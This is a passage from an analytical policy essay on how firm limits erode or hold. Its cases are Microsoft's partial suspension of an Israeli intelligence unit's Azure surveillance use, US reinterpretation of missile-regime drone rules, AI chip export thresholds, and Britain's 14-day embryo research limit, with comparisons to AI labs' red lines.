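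Employees and investors had been pressing the company for some time. Microsoft workers founded a group called No Azure for Apartheid in 2024, and in May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. More than a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares, a tiny part of the company, asked it to review how it monitored customers for misuse. The May review was a response to concerns from staff and the public, so protest could get Microsoft to investigate, but the information about where to look came from people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence who were willing to talk to reporters. Enforcement of a red line cannot depend on such people coming forward every time.

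Microsoft may also have enforced its terms because a breach put the company itself at legal risk. IHRB reports that the company was alarmed because servers in Europe exposed it to European Union law. Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

### What stopped and where the data went

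Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions held by one unit in the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but the Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. The ministry continued to buy software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI tools such as translation. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent the surveillance from moving to one of them.

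Microsoft's own terms let it suspend a service over a breach "only to the extent reasonably necessary", and usually require it to give notice. Tillipman objects to termination as a remedy because it withdraws the whole technology, but a cloud company can switch off one subscription and leave the rest running. Microsoft therefore gave up only some revenue from one unit, which made the limit much cheaper to enforce.

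The surveillance may have continued elsewhere. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's report that the unit had kept up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, hastily moved it after the August article, and reportedly planned to use Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's summary mentions a planned move to a competing cloud but doesn't name the company. Military officials told Fabian, in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, that the unit had backed everything up before Microsoft cut it off and had lost no information.

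An Israeli security official also told the Associated Press that the decision did not damage the military's operational capabilities. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that the unit had lost access to Microsoft's large-scale data processing. Both accounts could be true if the unit kept its recordings and found other tools to search them.

If the recordings did go to Amazon, Palestinians gained little privacy from Microsoft's decision. Amazon might find it harder to remove them, because the Nimbus contract it shares with Google bars it from denying service to particular Israeli government bodies. It is unclear whether that contract would cover this data. The digital rights group EFF asked Amazon and Google how they were meeting their human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer. Microsoft ended its own part in the project,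 but there is no good evidence that this stopped the project.

### New procedures, the same terms

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was "stepping down", and praised his record (The National, 2026). Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his departure to an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, and reported that Microsoft France had taken over management of the Israeli office. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left. The investigation examined whether employees in Israel had fully informed the company's leaders about how the unit used Azure, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*.

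Microsoft closed the external review in June. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that the review's final report did not mention the departures and that nobody had examined the contents of the data. Microsoft promised to check national security contracts more strictly before signing them, and to periodically review how its policies apply as a project or the political situation changes. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through an internal portal, which gives those who trust it an alternative to leaking.

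Microsoft also promised to look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. An engineer with a foreign clearance may know what a customer is storing but be legally unable to tell headquarters. Microsoft said only that it would help employees understand how to "navigate" the requirements, which may not be enough if the customer's country legally forbids them to speak. OpenAI's cleared engineers could face a similar problem on the Pentagon's networks.

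The wording of the storage terms appears unchanged. The opening clauses of the Acceptable Use Policy were the same in August 2026 as in Microsoft's *For Online Services* in February 2025, before the case began. In its final summary, Microsoft describes its terms as prohibiting uses that "facilitate the mass surveillance of civilian populations", but the policy still does not contain those words. Adding them would make it harder for a later management to interpret the terms more loosely without anyone noticing.

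The company may come under pressure to do so. In August it appointed Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business for a decade, to lead the subsidiary, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026). *Behind the Intriguing Move in Israel's Computing Industry* (Gilad, 2026) described Microsoft as fighting to keep its hold in the Israeli government and defence establishment.

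### Too little, or too much power

Hossam Nasr, an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid whom Microsoft had fired, called the September decision an "unprecedented win" but objected that it covered only "a small subset of services to only one unit". Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, published in October 2025, includes a letter in which several rights groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. In December 2026, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

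These critics are right that the second review shows little about the rest of the military's subscriptions, since it covered only one newspaper's allegations about one unit. But many of them also want a ban on helping any military that commits abuses, which Microsoft has never adopted. Such a ban might give Microsoft a reason to cut off an army's email, while a ban on mass surveillance does not.

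The opposite worry is that a private company can disable part of a state's intelligence system. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, calls this power a "kill switch" and asks where it would end, since if Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, it might also have to worry about an agency's use of Word or Excel. Berger thinks a company that holds a security agency's data must be extremely cautious before cutting off access, and that American lawmakers could consider giving the federal government a say in the decision. He does not rule out company intervention, though. Courts tend to defer to security agencies in wartime, and he doubts that Unit 8200 could regulate itself after it failed to foresee the October 7 attack, so a supplier may be one of the few checks left.

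Smith answered that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to sell. That is a good defence of refusing a customer, but it doesn't address the danger of withdrawing a service that a security agency already depends on. The danger was small here if the Israeli officials were right that they had lost nothing, but an agency with less warning could lose intelligence it needed. Berger expects agencies to rely less on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if such cut-offs become common. Agencies could instead keep their suppliers and insist on contracts that give the suppliers no right to refuse, as the Pentagon began to do three months after Berger wrote.

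## Export controls: missile and drone transfers, and AI chips

Governments were restricting sales of sensitive technology long before AI companies wrote usage policies, and they publish most revisions to those restrictions. Their export controls include flat bans, numerical thresholds and case-by-case review, sometimes in the same document. Here the government sets the limits and companies press it to loosen them, unlike in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

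### A threshold, a presumption and a ban

In 1987 the United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members apply common guidelines when deciding whether to allow exports of missiles and the means to make them. It now has 35 members. It is not a treaty and has no enforcement body, and its guidelines leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

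The strictest limits apply to Category I, which includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The CSIS paper *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes a history of the negotiations by Richard Speier, which traces both numbers to a Pentagon working group in 1983. The group based the weight on a nuclear weapons laboratory's estimate that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state could soon build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. It based the distance on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread.

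The Guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" transfers of complete Category I systems, whatever the purpose. A member government may approve a transfer only on "rare occasions", after the buyer's government has given binding assurances about how the system will be used. The Guidelines ban all transfers of production facilities for these systems "until further notice".

A presumption of denial falls between a rule and a standard. Payload and range determine whether it applies, and when it does, officials usually refuse the transfer. They use judgement only when someone asks for an exception, and that person has to make the case for it. An official with doubts should refuse under a presumption of denial, but could go either way in ordinary case-by-case review, which members use for the less sensitive Category II. The presumption works much like the heavy burden of proof that Rizzo and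 Whitman suggest for allowing a few exceptions without losing the limit.

The ban on exporting factories has held better than the presumption against exporting complete systems. The United States has loosened its treatment of complete systems three times since 2020. The first two changes did not alter the ban, and the third, in September 2025, concerned requests to export drones rather than drone factories.

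This is some evidence for flat bans, but the two limits have not faced the same pressure. Manufacturers had much less reason to lobby against the ban on exporting drone factories, because selling a customer a factory creates a competitor, while selling it a drone leaves room for later sales. The ban may soon face more pressure, because CSIS wants the United States to help allies such as Japan and Australia produce long-range missiles themselves. The words "until further notice" would make the ban easy to lift.

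### How a Reaper stopped counting as a missile

The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone, can carry about 1,700 kilograms and has a range of roughly 1,850 kilometres, far above both Category I thresholds. The MTCR's own summary of Category I explicitly lists "target and reconnaissance drones", though the Jerusalem Post describes the regime as a missile agreement that came to cover military drones as they spread.

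For years the presumption kept sales low. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) names Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime, as countries that had received Category I drones from the United States. According to Kimball's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (2020), the United States turned down requests from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for drones with large payloads.

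In 2017 the United States began asking the other members to relax the guidelines. In March 2018 it proposed moving drones below a certain top speed into Category II. American officials revised the proposal repeatedly to meet objections, but members can change the regime's text only by consensus, which they did not reach.

On July 24, 2020, the Trump administration announced that it would unilaterally treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour. The Reaper's top speed is below 500. The Biden administration kept this policy, and in January 2025 it gave officials more discretion to approve Category I transfers of both missiles and drones to certain partners, while keeping the strong presumption of denial.

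The second Trump administration went further on September 15, 2025. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had approved a change under which the State Department would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. The comparison matters because the Guidelines exempt manned aircraft, even though an F-16 can deliver a nuclear bomb.

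| Period | Reaper's category in the MTCR text | How Washington treats a request to buy one |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to July 2020 | Category I | Strong presumption of denial |
| July 2020 to September 2025 | Category I | Case by case, as if it were in Category II |
| Since September 2025 | Category I | Case by case, as if it were a fighter jet |

The American list of controlled weapons did not change in 2025 either, as the National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) notes. Officials reinterpreted the rules both times, more loosely the second time. The 2020 policy still set a speed above which drones remained under the presumption, but in 2025 officials did not specify which models would qualify.

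Washington removed a whole class of aircraft from the category subject to the presumption of denial, rather than defending these sales as the "rare occasions" that the Guidelines allow. Such a presumption can keep exceptions rare, but it gives little protection if the party that wants the exceptions also decides what the presumption covers.

Washington also made a smaller change in January 2026, loosening controls without reinterpreting anything. It rewrote its own regulations to make it easier for companies to export certain civil drones, including long-range cargo drones and agricultural sprayers, to allies, according to Warner Norcross + Judd's *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs* (2026). These drones fall below the Category I threshold, so the regime's strong presumption of denial did not apply.

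### Lost sales, Chinese drones and allies' needs

The government was open about its commercial reasons. Kimball reports that large American weapons manufacturers had lobbied for years for faster drone exports. The White House argued in 2020 that the "outdated standards" gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime and left allies with inferior equipment. In 2025 an official told Reuters that the new policy would make the United States the leading supplier of drones, rather than leaving that position to Turkey and China. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that the change could allow a sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

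CSIS argues more convincingly that refusing these sales did not keep drones from spreading. Countries that could not buy American drones built their own or bought Chinese ones, which come without the restrictions on use that Washington attaches. Under the regime's "no undercut" policy, members agree to refuse an export that another member has refused. China agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines but is not a member. AI labs face the same problem when a competitor will accept a contract they refuse, and they don't have even a partial agreement not to undercut one another.

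The argument from allies' needs is less convincing in its best-known example. CSIS blames the regime for Ukraine flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones when Russia invaded in 2022. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far less than the Category I threshold, so the strong presumption did not prevent an American company from selling something similar. In 2020, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said the new policy would not win back customers from China or Israel because the world market was moving towards smaller drones, which Category I did not cover.

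The threshold was also arguably too broad. Its purpose was to stop the spread of vehicles for delivering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while buyers mostly want slow drones for surveillance and conventional strikes. Reports in 2014 and 2018 from RAND, a research organisation, played down the risk that buyers would turn such drones into cruise missiles. An exception for slow aircraft might therefore have served the regime's purpose well. But the other members had the chance to adopt one and did not, and Washington acted as though they had.

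In February 2018, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the controls on drones could legitimise later relaxing them on ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, because armies were increasingly using those too. After the 2025 change, CSIS made almost exactly that argument, calling the drone policy a step in the right direction and urging the government to replace the presumption of denial with a "strong presumption for approval" for missile sales to close allies.

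The government has not done so, and the war in Ukraine probably did more than the drone precedent to make missiles acceptable. But a separate American limit, on the range of South Korea's missiles, did disappear in steps. It was 180 kilometres in 1979. The two governments raised it to 300 kilometres in 1997 and 800 in 2012, and abolished it in 2021. CSIS thinks the threat from North Korea made each change a practical necessity. That may be right, but it means the limit did not stay in place even though it was always a precise number.

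Commercial pressure explains the loosening of drone export limits better than changes of government do. Lost sales were a concern under every administration. Both reinterpretations came under Trump, but Biden kept the first and added a relaxation of his own. The form of the limit mostly affected how it was loosened, since one government could reinterpret the text on its own but changing it required the consent of 35.

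### Chips designed to fit under the line

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Federal Register notice of a later rule lists military and intelligence uses of such chips, including mass surveillance. A company needed a licence, which BIS would presumptively deny, if a chip met both of two thresholds:

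- a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
- a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. About a month later, Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. The A800 had the same score, but its connection ran at 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

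The company then did the same with its next generation. The H800 scored 15,824, more than three times the first threshold, but still needed no licence because its connection to other chips was slower. Slow connections make it harder to train a large model, since the work is spread over many chips, but engineers can work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

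Nvidia broke no rule, but its behaviour illustrates Duncan Kennedy's objection that under clear rules people can see exactly how much they can get away with. A vague ban on "chips useful for military AI" might have made the company more cautious, but BIS would have had to judge every product, and Nvidia would have argued about each one.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from splitting one powerful chip into several smaller ones. The A800 and H800 became subject to the presumption of denial.

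Nvidia responded with the H20. Its score was 148 × 16 = 2,368, and with an area of about 814 square millimetres its density was 2.9. At that density the controls began at a score of 2,400, so the chip was 32 points below the threshold. It also had very fast memory, which helps a great deal in running a trained model but did not count toward the 2023 thresholds.

Up to this point, the form of the limit explains most of what happened. The threshold was precise, so Nvidia designed chips just below it, and the same administration that wrote the threshold tightened it in response.

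### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration next changed its policy without changing the published thresholds, and not because of any flaw in them. In April 2025 it informed Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July it said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to trade negotiations over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

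On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this on January 15, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

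The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The chip itself is the same whichever rule one applies, but the result is not:

| Rule | Threshold | The H200's figure | Result for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 or more, and connection of 600 GB/s or more | 15,824 and 900 GB/s | Presumption of denial |
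| October 2023 | Score of 4,800 or more | 15,824 | Presumption of denial |
| January 2026 | Score below 21,000, and memory below 6,500 GB/s | 15,824 and 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |

AMD's MI325X, another example in the January rule, scores about 20,900, just below the new threshold. Nvidia redesigned its chips in 2022 to meet the government's threshold, but in 2026 the government chose one that existing chips already met.

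Under the rule, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and it may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its users, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The presumption of denial still applies to stronger chips and to Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

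BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal. The form of a limit therefore affects how often people test it. A lab that replaces a red line with case-by-case review should also expect more requests from its military customer, including some the customer wouldn't have bothered to make before.

The officials who decide these cases are not neutral. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on imported chips at the same performance thresholds. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the tariff is probably how the government collects its share of each sale, which gives it a reason to approve them. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler also pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to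 three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

From December 2025 through May 2026, the US government approved exports of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to records that a House committee released in November. The four buyers that the committee highlighted, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Being on that list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips, but the government would have been unlikely to approve these exports under a presumption of denial.

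Far fewer chips reached China than the United States approved. The released entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that by August the first deliveries were arriving under China's own case-by-case import licences, and that Chinese-made chips already dominated the market. At that stage, Beijing was limiting the trade more than Washington was.

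### The rule of November 2026

The latest American rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, tightens the controls again. Earlier rules focused on where the chips went, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but excludes some American-owned businesses.

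The total includes data centres that operators have linked together, so a company can't reduce it just by splitting its chips between buildings. But the US government has to find out who is renting the chips. Once they are running in a foreign data centre, it depends largely on the operator and the exporter for that information, much as an AI lab depends on its customer for information once a model is on a classified network.

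The rule came a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal that increased fears of Chinese access to the company's chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. BIS relaxed the limit in January and issued a stricter one in November under the same president, so a change of government can't be the cause, and political alarm is a better explanation.

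A change of government did affect another rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's administration issued in its last days in January 2025. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, so it stayed on the books for 18 months after the government had publicly said it would not enforce it.

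Morrison Foerster nevertheless sees a clear trend since October 2022 towards wider controls on chips, with reversals along the way. The government loosened the limit on particular chips, including the H200, while extending its controls to more activities and places. Cromer (2026) takes the reversals more seriously, arguing in *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability* that the United States is moving away from a rules-based system, which gives countries such as India a reason to rely less on American technology.

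### Upkeep or erosion?

In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, Kessler defended the January rule by arguing that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". This argument is serious because a fixed threshold for computing power covers more ordinary products as chips improve. The October 2023 rule already caught Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, which scored about 5,285. If nobody raised the threshold, it would eventually cover cheap laptops, and the government would spend its time licensing products that gave China no advantage.

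But upkeep should preserve a limit's purpose. If the purpose here was to keep China a fixed distance behind the best American chips, this revision went further than upkeep required. In late 2023 the H20 scored 2,368, about 15 per cent of the 15,824 scored by Nvidia's leading H100. By January 2026 Nvidia was selling the B200, which scores about 36,000. Fifteen per cent of that is 5,400, and the H200 scores nearly three times as much. Even a comparison with the newer B300 would justify a score of only about 9,000. By this rough measure, advances in American chips explain some of the increase but not most of it.

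The government could reply that the H200 should be compared with Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C scores roughly 12,800, so the H200 is only moderately better than a chip China can make, though Huawei may not be able to make enough of them. That would be a good reason to raise the threshold, but it would also change the limit's purpose to withholding only what China lacks, and each improvement by Huawei would justify another increase. The drone policy rests on similar reasoning about Turkish and Chinese suppliers.

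The 500-kilogram threshold for missiles raises another doubt. It was based on the lightest bomb that a new nuclear state was expected to build. If engineers can now make lighter bombs or more destructive small payloads, keeping the threshold effective might mean lowering it. Washington instead revised its treatment of drones in the direction US manufacturers wanted. The chip controls look better in this respect, because BIS tightened them in 2023 when Nvidia found a way around them, and the government tightened them again in November 2026.

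A government could fix the method of revision in advance to separate routine updates from a weakening of the controls. BIS could, for example, set the threshold each year at 15 per cent of the score of the best chip on sale in the United States. The threshold would rise as chips improved, and Nvidia would know what to expect. An administration could still allow the H200, but it would have to change the percentage and explain why.

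## Embryo research: the 14-day limit

British law forbids scientists from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament set the limit in 1990 and has never changed it, although the regulator and a leading ethics council now want to roughly double it. The limit has lasted far longer than Google's weapons pledge or the American thresholds for AI chips, but for most of that time scientists were not able to keep an embryo alive long enough to break it.

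### A stage of development with a number behind it

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* lets researchers use human embryos only under licence, and no licence can cover an embryo in which the primitive streak has appeared. The streak is a band of cells that forms about two weeks after fertilisation and marks the body's future head-to-tail axis. Because people might disagree about when it appears, the Act treats it as present by the end of 14 days, counting from the day the egg and sperm were mixed. Time in the freezer does not count, so an embryo frozen after five days has nine left once thawed.

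A scientist who examined a 15-day-old embryo and saw no primitive streak would still have to stop. Because of the day limit, no one can prolong an experiment by interpreting "primitive streak" loosely, but the experiment must still end early if the streak forms on day 13. An AI lab could similarly add a numerical limit to a ban on "mass" surveillance, so that the customer could dispute only whether searches below the limit counted as "mass."

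For research on embryos up to 14 days old, the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), decides case by case whether a project serves one of the purposes Parliament has listed. In the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), the health lawyer Jonathan Montgomery explains that the rule separates questions the law treats as closed from those it leaves open. After day 14, the research is prohibited however important its results might be, and the HFEA cannot grant an exception because only Parliament can change the limit. At an AI lab, by contrast, the executives who apply a red line can usually also repeal it.

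### Warnock's number

The limit first appeared in a 1979 US government report on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), but it never became American law, according to the Baker Institute (2022), a policy centre in Texas. Britain's version came from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which the government appointed in 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born. The committee spent all of November 9, 1983 discussing whether to allow any experiments on embryos. Seven of its 16 members eventually dissented on embryo research, according to *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019), which draws on the committee's archives. The majority recommended allowing research under licence up to the 14th day and making it a crime to grow an embryo any longer, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

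The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested a limit of 17 days, when early neural development begins. The committee noted that someone worried mainly about pain might set the limit a few days before day 22 or 23, when the central nervous system begins to form, to be safe. It justified its choice of 14 days by linking the primitive streak to the beginning of a distinct individual. In Parliament, supporters added that an embryo cannot split into twins after that point. Montgomery writes that people have never agreed on why the streak matters morally, but didn't need to, because lawmakers can back the same limit for incompatible reasons.

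Warnock thought certainty mattered more than finding the perfect stage. In remarks quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), she said that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector can check such a limit by comparing two dates, without examining the embryo or knowing any embryology. She denied that the committee had picked the number at random. *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, from the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British fertility and genetics charity, likewise describes a pragmatic decision that took biology into account.

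On this argument, the limit works as a focal point, like "no gas" in Schelling's example, so 13 or 15 days would have served almost as well if everyone had settled on the same number. But the argument does little to help defend 14 days today. If the exact number was never important, a 28-day limit would be just as clear, and inspectors could check it too.

### Did the limit last because it cost nothing?

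Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, argues that the limit had little or no effect on scientists when Parliament adopted it, because they could not keep embryos alive for more than a few days. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she suggests the limit may have been "no more than a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

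The timing supports her. For about 25 years, laboratories could sustain embryos for only about a week, and Parliament kept the limit when it revised the Act in 2008. In 2016, teams at Rockefeller University in New York and the University of Cambridge reported keeping human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. PET's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* records that the results led some commentators to ask whether scientists should go further. By that December, the Nuffield Council, an independent ethics body, had gathered experts to discuss whether to review the law.

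Events since 2016 fit her explanation less well. British laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because their techniques fail, according to a June 2026 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Sarah Norcross, PET's director, says the limit also discourages projects that would only come close to it. The rule now holds back research, yet Parliament has not changed it. Its earlier lack of effect on research explains why hardly anyone attacked it before 2016, but not why it survived the following decade.

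Researchers also had a reason to defend the 14-day rule. In 1990 Parliament was choosing between banning all embryo research and permitting it within limits. The rule let ministers assure worried members that they were not voting for experiments on later-stage embryos. Franklin describes the result as a bargain in which scientists accepted very strict supervision in return for permission to work. Warnock feared that reopening the rule would endanger that permission. She told The Observer that opponents would use any attempt to extend the limit to attack all embryo research, and advised scientists to first make full use of the 14 days they had. The Pentagon has no such reason to protect a supplier's red line, because it can use AI without one.

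Inertia also helped preserve the limit, because a limit in statute can stay in place while ministers are busy with other things. In July 2025, the health minister Baroness Merron was asked about extending the limit and replied that her department had "no current plans" to do so (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). In June 2026, the government told the House of Lords that it had no time to reform the Act in that parliamentary session (Hansard, 2026). The government did not defend the 14-day limit on its merits in either reply.

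### The guideline moved before the statutes

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes guidelines that many universities, funders and journals follow. The 2016 edition prohibited culturing human embryos beyond 14 days. In May 2021 the society removed that prohibition without setting a new maximum, and called for public discussion. Under the new guidelines, where the public broadly supported longer culture and local law allowed it, a specialised review could decide whether a particular project justified the extra time.

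The society replaced the rule with case-by-case review five years after the experiments that made the rule matter. It didn't need any legislature's consent, and many of the people who wrote and used its guidelines worked in the field. The change removed the main international prohibition for scientists in countries without a statutory limit, though scientists elsewhere were still bound by their own laws.

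| Where | Form of the limit | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR | International guideline | The society | Ended its prohibition in 2021 |
| United States | No national statute; scientists follow guidelines | Scientific bodies, funders and institutions | The ISSCR change removed one of the main guidelines |
| Britain | Statute | Parliament | The regulator proposed 28 days in 2024; the law is unchanged |
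| Netherlands | Statute | Parliament | The Health Council advised 28 days in 2023 |
| France | Statute | Parliament, with periodic reviews | The next review is approaching |

A guideline can still restrain people. The New York team stopped its 2016 experiments before the limit, although no national law required it to. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*, which reports on a later British public dialogue, still lists the United States, Japan and China among the countries that observe the 14-day limit. The main change in 2021 was to the written permission. A scientist who goes past 14 days in a country without a statute can now point to a recognised review process, whereas before 2021 the whole profession would have called the work forbidden.

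The Dutch advice to move to 28 days, described in Bristows' *Human embryo research*, shows that statutory limits face the same pressure. France's bioethics law handles this pressure by requiring Parliament to re-examine the whole subject every few years. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next update might mean for embryos and for models built from stem cells. Under a fixed timetable, a limit can still be loosened, but nobody has to campaign for a review, and opponents know when to prepare.

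In 2024, Britain's HFEA announced that it wanted the limit extended. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that researchers would apply case by case to go beyond 14 days, with an absolute maximum of 28. The plan would keep a fixed limit but give the regulator discretion over two more weeks. Parliament would also have to remove the law's wording about the primitive streak, which would otherwise end every experiment at about the old limit. The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said it had considered the argument that scientists should learn more about the first 14 days before seeking an extension, but had found the case for extending the limit stronger.

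The proposal has since gained support, but no legislation has followed. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for the June debate, proposed reforms on patient safety, online services and penalties, but not on the 14-day limit. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended a limit of 30 days.

### Embryos that nobody fertilised

While scientists argued about the 14-day limit, others were developing embryo models, which the Act did not foresee. Under the right conditions, human stem cells can organise themselves into these structures, which resemble an early embryo. In 2023 a group at Israel's Weizmann Institute reported a model similar to an embryo at about 14 days, made without egg or sperm. Such models could help explain miscarriage and test whether medicines are safe in pregnancy, and researchers can make them in large numbers.

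The original Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". An embryo model involves no fertilisation, so it fell outside that wording. This problem had already arisen with cloning in 2001, when an anti-abortion group argued in court that the Act did not cover cloned embryos because they were not created by fertilisation. The group won at first, but in 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Parliament had meant to cover live human embryos however scientists made them. In 2008 Parliament removed fertilisation from the main definition, which now refers to "a live human embryo".

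That wording avoids one gap but leaves unclear how closely a model must resemble an embryo to count as one. In its June briefing, the Nuffield Council treats models as outside the present British framework but warns that the uncertainty could lead to legal action that halts the research. Australian law defines an embryo partly by its potential to develop, and according to the briefing, interpreting that law to include models has effectively stopped work on them there. A definition based on how something is made is easy to apply until someone finds another way to make it, while one based on what it can do covers new inventions but may restrict some that nobody meant to include.

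The 14-day count is also a poor fit for stem-cell-based embryo models. A model can skip the first days of development, so its age in the dish is a poor guide to its stage, and 14 days of culture might take it well past the point the limit was meant to protect. Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, cites experiments with such models and longer embryo culture as the two developments that prompted calls to rethink the rule. Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, reports on an ethical framework for these models from the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues.

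For now, British researchers follow a voluntary code that PET and the research network Cambridge Reproduction published in 2024. The Nuffield Council wants the law to state that embryo models are not embryos and to ban anyone from implanting one in a person or an animal. In 2025 the ISSCR, which had relaxed its rule on embryos, prohibited growing models to the point where they might survive. Some limits in this field have therefore tightened while the best-known one, the 14-day limit, came under pressure.

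### A slope, or an open change of mind?

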